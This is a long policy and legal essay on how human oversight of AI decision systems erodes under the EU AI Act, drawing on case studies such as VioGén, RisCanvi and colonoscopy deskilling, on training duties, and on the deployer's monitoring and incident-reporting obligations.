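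Officers can raise the score by hand if they see a greater danger. AlgorithmWatch, citing a 2014 study, reports that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) cites officials who gave about the same figure, although police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. If the officials' figure comes from the 2014 study, it can't show whether officers' checking held steady or declined over the following decade.

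Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the 95% figure that Spain has in effect left the decision to an algorithm. Eticas, which examines the social effects of algorithms, worked with a women's foundation to reconstruct the system from outside, because the Interior Ministry had not taken up its offers of a free internal audit. A longer account by Eticas in the AI Incident Database reports that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. This finding matters more for drift, and it is what Rasmussen's pressure towards least effort would predict, but the evidence for it is thin. Ministry sources told elDiario.es that the audit rested on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007, and Eticas itself says that its sample is not representative.

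Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, sees the 95% differently. He told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their subjective judgements. This could be true, as officers may have learned from hundreds of cases that the score is usually sound. But the 95% could also result from officers learning that nothing visible happens when they stop second-guessing the score.

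Data on what later happened to the women don't show how well officers catch the system's mistakes either. The New York Times reports Interior Ministry data that about 8% of the women scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. The rate rises with the score, so the score carries some information, but 8% is high for a risk called negligible. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review looked at 98 of these killings and found that the woman's score had been negligible or low in 55 of them. The killings can't be used to measure how good officers are at catching mistakes, because they leave out any woman who is alive because an officer raised her score. They do show that a missed mistake can end in a woman's death. The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January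 2025, as The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. Prison professionals make the final decision on parole and can disagree with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* found that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, and that about 750 people use the system daily. In ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Agreement may therefore be less worrying here, since some prisoners would gain if staff simply deferred to the tool. Castillo also notes that RisCanvi is high-risk under the AI Act, so the Catalan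 authorities will have to assign overseers to it once the duties apply.

RisCanvi's growing scope and out-of-date assessments bear on erosion more directly than the agreement rate does. Euronews (2024) reports that it was first meant for certain prisoners, such as murderers and sex offenders, but that the authorities later extended it to the general prison population, and by 2022 it directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people. Each assessment scores a prisoner on 43 risk factors and is valid for six months, and a scheduled review of this kind should resist drift. Yet Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet done one or because it had expired. Without the share of all prisoners who lacked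 a valid assessment, this doesn't show that the gaps led to violence. But it does show that a large backlog of reviews can build up even when review dates are fixed.

In Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people, software sorted jobseekers into profiles and job centre staff had the final say. As in Spain, staff seldom overruled the software.

### What a low override rate shows

The override rate can be low whether oversight is excellent or absent. Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and raise the software's score for 50 of them, an override rate of 5%. If the software had underrated 60 women, including all 50 whose scores were raised, the officers caught 83% of the errors. If it had underrated 200 women, including only 20 of those 50, they caught 10%.

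The override rate does limit how many errors officers can have corrected. If they changed 50 scores, and independent evidence showed that the software had underrated 200 women, they caught at most 25% of those errors. A low override rate is therefore alarming when the system is known to err often, but it is hard to interpret if the error rate is unknown. A fall in the override rate over time, with the same system and similar cases, is better evidence of drift in oversight than any single figure.

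Close agreement between staff and software may matter under data protection law even if the staff are right. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a deployer can comply with Article 26(2) of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### An experiment with discriminatory advice

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that responding to these figures by telling staff to overrule the system more often could fail badly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a lending game, in which they received a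 sum, saw it triple, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually performed. Roughly a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

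The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without a model, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Yet the reviewers often rejected the model's advice. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with a model than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow the model algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals' decisions still reflected the model's prejudice, because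 which advice they rejected had little to do with its flaws, so a high override rate is no better evidence of good oversight than a low one.

The experiment is limited as evidence about the Act, because the stakes were a few euros and 12 choices in one sitting can't show how a reviewer will behave in the third year. The follow-up interviews with 13 participants are in some ways more useful. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for better guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out to be correct. They were short of the authority and support that Article 26(2) requires overseers to have.

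### The dispute over relying on overseers

In a much-cited paper on government algorithms, Green (2022) argues that policies of this kind rest on an unexamined belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's harsher claim, that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. The worry is that an agency unable to defend a system on its merits can say that a human makes the decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong. With VioGén, the ministry can say that the officer was free to raise the score, the officer can say that the score was low, and the woman's family cannot tell who made the decision.

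Green would move the burden to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the system. This is a stricter test than Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have certain qualities but does not require proof that people with those qualities catch errors.

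Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination did better than either alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. As systems improve, a typical reviewer may therefore make results worse overall. This comparison concerns average accuracy, though, and the Act's overseers are there mainly to catch the rare output that breaches somebody's rights. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having, but only if they catch those cases.

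Laux and Ruschemeier accept that oversight has a place in the law but doubt that anybody can enforce it as written, because awareness is a state of mind and automation bias is hard to prove. A single bad decision is rarely enough, since anyone can make a mistake, so an authority would need a series of decisions or an expensive re-enactment. They expect cases to depend on experts who examine the working conditions, for example by checking time stamps to see how long each review took.

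It can also be hard to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider counts selection as fair if every group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but the overseer may still judge the outcome fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. If an inspector can't tell whether an overseer who approved the shortlist was biased towards the machine or exercising judgement, the inspector can't easily count missed errors.

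Defenders of oversight mostly concede that appointing an overseer proves little, but they argue that the surrounding arrangements can make oversight work and that the law should require evidence that they do. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* lists successes: drivers have taken over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, child welfare experts in the UK have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and ordinary users have spotted chatbots' factual errors. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they had used it repeatedly and been told how it worked. It therefore proposes that the Act require tests of human oversight.

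Gaudeul and colleagues similarly conclude from their own data that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build oversight systems, in which somebody also reviews the overrides for bias, monitors outcomes, and tells reviewers how their decisions turned out. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards, which are still in preparation, to require providers, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI. They think testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be best, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find that too costly for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist that psychologists have verified.

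Despite the difference in tone, both camps would give little weight to an untested appointment. Green wants evidence before an agency may rely on overseers, and the defenders want tests of the overseers it already has. The Act requires deployers to appoint overseers, or on the broad reading to keep those appointments adequate, but it leaves testing optional. A checklist or a single test before launch would also miss any later decline, since a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors in the first month may catch 30% in the thirtieth. To resist drift, how often the deployer repeats the test probably matters more than how good the first one was.

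### When the system acts by itself

All of this assumes that somebody has an output to accept or reject, but AI agents often don't provide one. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people, and describe a trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude manage an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock to what employees wanted. It also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. A manager who approved each sale might have passed most of them, because a single discount is unremarkable and the fault lay in the pattern of sales.

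Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat this as a structural limit. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. If the leader approves every reply, the agent saves no time. If the leader looks only at monthly totals, a breach of confidentiality is discovered after the damage is done. Better training wouldn't remove this dilemma.

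Data that Anthropic published in 2026 on the use of its agents show that as users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. The interruptions suggest that at least some users have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble and stepping in, although the approval figures alone look like a gradual loss of oversight. It is hard to tell how well these users catch problems, because a count of interruptions, like an override rate, leaves out the times when somebody should have interrupted but didn't. Agent users also choose their own tools and bear many of the consequences themselves, unlike a police officer scoring a stranger's risk.

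For deployers, the finding complicates Article 26(2). A firm that counted approvals as proof of oversight would push its staff towards clicking "yes" hundreds of times a day, which is likely to cause automation bias. Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. The person responsible first writes down the rules, values and limits the agent must respect and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, they inspect what it did and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues consider this arguably compatible with Article 14, and they keep live intervention for cases specified in the rules.

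This kind of overseer needs competence in drafting good policies more than in spotting bad files, and support in the form of time to read logs. The oversight can also erode. A research leader who reads the agent's log every Friday in the first month may skim it by the sixth, while still relying on rules written before the group took on a project with confidential data. The agent would follow those rules and have no reason to stop and ask.

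## Training and AI literacy, and whether skills last

The Act relies on training to make staff competent, and the training duty applies much more widely than the duty to assign overseers. Article 4 covers people who work with any AI system, even in an office that only uses a chatbot to draft letters. Neither the article's original wording nor the softer version of July 2026 sets how often an organisation must train people, and studies of doctors who work with AI give some reason to doubt that one course is enough.

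### What Article 4 requires now

The Act defines "AI literacy" as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The 2024 text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The European Union has since amended the article. It now requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, and states that providers and deployers do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual.

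Organisations must still adapt their AI literacy measures to what staff already know, the setting, and the people the system will be used on. A benefits office whose clerks use a chatbot to answer disabled claimants should therefore do more than a design studio that uses one to name colour schemes.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 text already qualified the duty with "to their best extent", so an employer that made a serious effort and fell short was not necessarily in breach. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new duty as a binding "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a result. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), expects organisations to document their training and awareness programmes but not to have to certify that any individual is competent.

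But the old text did contain a target for what staff knew, though a vague one, because the Act never defined "sufficient" literacy. If staff had forgotten their training, an inspector could argue that their literacy was no longer sufficient and ask what the employer had done about it. The new text describes only what the employer does, so a recruiter who took a course in 2025 and remembers none of it in 2028 has not fallen below any required level.

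One could still argue that the duty continues. "Development" suggests a process, and recital 8 of the amendment says that people should develop AI literacy through lifelong learning. On that reading, a single webinar in 2025 does little to support anyone's development three years later. An authority could reasonably take this view, but the article sets no training interval for it to enforce. The employer also doesn't have to train people again after a new version of the system or a run of mistakes.

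### Why lawmakers softened the duty

Recital 8 gives three reasons: stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of provider and deployer; data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms; and AI literacy should be a strategic priority for organisations "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

The burden on small firms is a fair concern, although the recital gives no figures and the old text already let a bakery do less than a hospital. The last reason is weaker. Organisations may well prioritise literacy in the year they buy a system, but, as with Rasmussen's safety campaigns, they need continued pressure afterwards, and a legal duty is one way to provide it.

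The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have gone further, taking the duty off companies and telling the Commission and member states to encourage them instead. The Council also favoured a voluntary model, while Parliament wanted to keep a binding duty and word it more prescriptively. According to A&O Shearman, the final text rejects the Council's model but stops short of Parliament's. The EU's data protection authorities had objected to the Commission's version in a joint opinion in January 2026, arguing that a public duty to promote literacy should supplement the companies' duty, not replace it.

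The compromise also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The amendment sets no deadline for either. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), published the day after the amendment took effect, describes both as still to come. (AI Campus, a German provider of courses that help organisations comply, welcomed the survival of Article 4.) The examples will not bind anyone, but employers will probably copy them. If they show firms repeating a short test every year, many firms may do so, and if they show a one-off online course, that will probably become the norm.

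The amendment did not change the stricter competence and training requirements in Article 26(2), as Lewis Silkin points out. In a bank, these requirements cover the officer who reviews credit scores. A colleague who only types in applicants' details is not an overseer, so only Article 4 applies, although a typing error can harm an applicant as much as a careless review.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

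The usual argument for AI literacy training is that people who know how AI fails will be better at catching its failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course, far more training than most office workers are likely to get. The course covered what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

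Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary reference sources and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the chatbot's unmodified suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

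Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor belonged to, scored the reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and doctors with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about twice the average gap, or roughly 28 points.

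The trial shows that 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, so the course may still have helped. The trial also can't show how fast the benefit of a course fades, because it tested each doctor only once.

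The same group also published a much more favourable result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the preprint of an earlier trial, describes 60 doctors who had also received AI training. This time the researchers randomised access to the chatbot. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches, reports that doctors with GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those without it. An employer that kept staff from using the chatbot for fear of automation bias would have missed a large gain.

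The training may not explain that gain. In another trial, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though the model scored 92% on its own. Perhaps those doctors didn't know how to use it. But the trials also differed in which doctors took part and how well they did unaided, and none randomised who received training. The effect of AI literacy courses on people's judgement is therefore still largely unknown, even in medicine, where researchers have studied it most.

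Professional experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough for a deployer to rely on seniority. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Of the 40 test suggestions, 12 were wrong, a far higher share than a real product would get wrong, so the results are a poor guide to the rate of mistakes in a hospital.

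Training has limits partly because knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from recognising one. A doctor can learn in an afternoon that chatbots invent plausible diagnoses, but to see that a particular diagnosis is wrong, the doctor has to work through the case, which is the effort the chatbot was supposed to save. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more in tasks such as mammography, where the software marks a spot and the person reading the scan can look at it. No trial has tested this explanation.

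Marks on an image create a different problem, because readers may stop searching unmarked areas. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The drop does not reflect lost skill, since the same readers found more of these cancers without the AI.

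### Endoscopists before and after AI

If people search less while the software is on, they may also search less well when it is off. The standard reference on this question is a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen in real time.

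*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced AI software at the end of 2021, as part of a larger trial. After the introduction, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The comparison leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to let doctors get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

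| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the clinics introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, within months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The association held after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

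The last row of the table matters most for a deployer. A clinic manager who compared AI days with non-AI days would see 25.3% against 22.4% and conclude that the software was helping. Both figures are lower than the clinics' earlier 28.4%, although the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison groups were already used to working with it. To avoid this mistake, a deployer has to measure how its staff perform before it switches the system on. Neither Article 4 nor Article 26 expressly requires that measurement.

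The study has serious weaknesses, most of which the paper lists. The periods before and after were not randomised, so anything else that changed at the turn of the year could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The fall was also steepest where detection had been highest. At one clinic, detection fell 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%, which may partly reflect an unusually high rate that autumn.

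The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. If they missed more growths, these may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

If detection fell because the clinics nearly doubled their throughput, and not because skills eroded, that is still not very reassuring for oversight. A refresher course on AI would not have reduced the workload.

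### Replies and contrary results

In one of several letters the journal printed about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), writing under the same title, accept the finding but object to treating it as a reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias, a lapse of judgement at the bedside, from what they call skill reallocation, which happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmless unless the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong.

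They want hospitals to go beyond a course by recording performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and by scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They also want this training to include AI literacy, including the duties under the AI Act. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for AI-off sessions especially for trainees, who may learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field needs rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real.

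One trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of the doctors' 5,013 colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than the adenoma rate because it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

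| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Some individuals got better and some worse.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. On that account, the Polish doctors had picked up a habit of relying on help rather than lost a skill. The experienced Norwegians may never have formed the habit, because the software did not improve their results and some doctors found its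 sound signal disturbing.

The Norwegian result is encouraging for a hospital whose software breaks down for a month, but less so for oversight. Overseers normally work alongside the system regularly, as in the Polish study, and a skill that returns after the system is gone is of little use for catching its mistakes while it is running. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a modest decline. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

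A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

The evidence that AI erodes a professional's underlying skill is thin and contested. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal that still needs confirmation. There is better evidence, though mostly from experiments, that people miss errors while using AI, even when they are trained or experienced. If that is the main problem, repeating the same course every year may not help much, and an employer would learn more by regularly checking which errors its staff catch.

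### How EU law keeps airport screeners in practice

EU law already requires such checks for airport screeners, who look at X-ray images of bags that hardly ever contain a weapon. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. A loan officer who reviews a system that is right 98 times in 100 is in much the same position.

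Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, which contains detailed rules for aviation security, sets requirements for screeners' alertness rather than leaving it to the employer's judgement. The table lists these requirements as adopted in 2015.

| | Article 4 of the AI Act | X-ray screeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard for the individual | No guaranteed level | A standardised image recognition test |
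| Repeat training | No interval | At least six hours of image training and testing every six months, or continuous training with planted images |
| Repeat certification | None | At least every three years, with the image test and an evaluation of performance on the job |
| If the person does not pass | No stated consequence | Loss of the authorisation, normally within three months |

The regulation also limits the workload, and the AI Act has no comparable rule. When images arrive continuously, a person screening cabin bags should normally review them for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from the images.

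Software plants a picture of a gun, knife or bomb in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the machine shows that the threat was fictitious, and if the screener lets it pass, the machine reports the miss. This can replace the six hours of separate training if the library holds at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of working hours on such equipment. Screeners see threats more often and learn at once what they missed. The employer also gets a running catch rate for each screener, a figure that deployers of AI usually lack.

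The evidence for the method is reasonable but indirect. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards. This supports the principle but doesn't show how many real weapons the planted images help screeners find, and airports can't easily count the weapons that got through. Screeners may also improve more at spotting the images in the library than at spotting weapons they have never seen.

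A bank could copy the method by slipping wrong recommendations into its officers' queue. This would be harder than adding a gun to an X-ray, because somebody has to write a convincing file, experts have to agree that the recommendation is wrong, and the bank has to stop the false case before it affects a real customer. The bank would also need many planted errors to measure how often officers catch them. If an officer catches 12 of 20, the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 80%. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 40%, the bank would need around 100 planted errors in each period. One officer would rarely see that many, but a team of ten could split them, with ten each.

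Such a programme would be excessive for a bakery's chatbot, and Article 4 rightly doesn't require it. It seems proportionate for the overseers of a high-risk system. They must have the "necessary" competence, which gives an authority some basis for asking how the deployer knows that they still have it.

To test how well doctors find polyps, hospitals can use recorded examinations or, as van de Sande and colleagues propose, switch the software off from time to time. The Polish clinics noticed their decline only because the trial included examinations without the software. If the software helps, though, patients examined while it is off lose that benefit. Recorded examinations avoid this problem, but doctors who know they are being tested may search harder than usual.

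## Monitoring the system and reporting incidents

Article 26(5) contains the deployer duties that most clearly continue for as long as the deployer uses a high-risk system. Under the text on the European Commission's help desk, the deployer must monitor the system's operation, pass relevant information to the provider, suspend use if the system may present a risk, and report serious incidents. These duties all concern the system, and the paragraph doesn't mention the people who oversee it.

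### What the deployer has to watch

Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider again decides what they monitor. If the provider of a credit-scoring system instructs banks to watch for missing data, outages and sudden changes in the share of applicants refused, a bank that does so probably complies. If the provider also instructed banks to test every quarter how many of the system's errors their officers catch, they would have to do that too. But Article 26(5) doesn't require the provider to ask for such a test, and it sets no frequency for monitoring.

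"Operation" could be read to cover the officers too, since a system that only makes recommendations has no effect until somebody acts on them. The rest of the paragraph fits this reading badly. The deployer follows the system's manual when monitoring and sends the information to the system's provider. The remedy is to stop using the system, whereas a bank whose officers had stopped reading the files would first give them fewer files.

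The provider also has a monitoring duty. The European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Some of this data may come from deployers. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could help in Schnurr's hospital example, where an update to one vendor's risk model disrupted another vendor's ward alarm, but only if the hospital told the vendors what it was seeing.

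Providers collect the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. If a provider learned that officers at forty banks accept 99.9% of its system's recommendations, it would have reason to ask whether people can still oversee the system effectively. It could include override rates, or even catch rates, in its monitoring plan. Article 72 doesn't expressly require this, and few vendors will want to collect evidence that customers accept their product's mistakes.

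The 2026 amendment made it less likely that all providers will collect the same figures. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. According to the recitals, lawmakers wanted binding uniform rules only where strictly necessary and wanted providers to be free to tailor their monitoring.

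This is reasonable, because a surgical robot and a CV-sorting tool fail in different ways. But a binding template could have required every provider of credit-scoring software to ask banks for the same measure of human checking, and an authority could then have compared the banks. It is unknown whether the Commission would have included such a measure. It can still put one in the voluntary template, though providers could leave it out.

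### When a deployer must stop

A deployer must suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may cause it to present a risk, even if there is no proof and no one has been injured. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay.

The European Commission's *Article 79* takes the meaning of "risk" from EU product law and limits it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The definition sets no numerical limit, so a bank whose system has caused 16 wrong decisions a month for years may well regard 18 as acceptable, and 20 the year after that. NASA's engineers and managers also judged each new sign of O-ring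 damage acceptable.

It is unclear whether weak oversight can make a system risky in this sense, but the reference to normal conditions of use suggests that it can. In the bank example in the first section, wrong decisions doubled from 16 to 32 a month when the officers grew tired, although the software was as accurate as before. If the officers are normally tired, using the system has become more dangerous, and the bank arguably has reason to suspend it.

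But the duty to suspend refers to use in accordance with the instructions. If the instructions call for careful review and the bank's officers no longer provide it, the bank is departing from them and breaching Article 26(1). Yet on a literal reading, it wouldn't have to suspend the system or tell anyone. A careless deployer might therefore be allowed to keep using a faulty system that a careful deployer would have to suspend. A court would probably try to avoid that result, though the wording makes this difficult.

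The consequences of reporting may also discourage deployers from looking for problems. A deployer that reports a risk has to stop using the system, and the authority may then check whether the system complies with the whole Act. If the authority finds a breach, it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. Article 26(5) doesn't offer a milder first step, such as keeping the system running while a second person reviews every case. A deployer that has never measured its officers' performance is unlikely to have a reason to suspend the system because of it.

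Few deployers seem to have decided in advance what would make them stop using a system. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations, which often could not say whom their staff would alert about a problem or when they would stop using the system. Sharma's company sells help with this kind of problem, and a dozen clients are not a representative sample. Still, it is better for a firm to write down a threshold for stopping before launch than to choose one later, when its staff may be used to the errors.

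### Reporting serious incidents

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* places the main duty to report on the provider, which must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link between the system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely. The maximum reporting periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

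| Event | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

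The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would give deployers 24 hours to report an incident. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. A small recruitment firm could then have to investigate software whose workings it has never seen.

The Commission was due to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft, on 26 September. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendment. The amendment postponed Article 26 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter containing Articles 72, 73 and 79. Providers' reporting duties have therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, although it is unclear which systems they cover while the classification rules are not in force.

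Under the draft, a system can cause harm indirectly, through a person who relies on it. One example is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. A hospital therefore couldn't avoid reporting the incident simply by pointing out that a doctor made the final decision.

However, the draft also leaves out incidents that are due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A deployer might use this exception to blame the reviewer. If a loan officer accepts a plainly wrong score on a busy afternoon, the bank can call that the officer's error. The draft doesn't settle whether such an error is unexpected, but the better answer is that it isn't. The Act warns of automation bias, so providers and deployers can foresee that some reviewers will accept wrong outputs.

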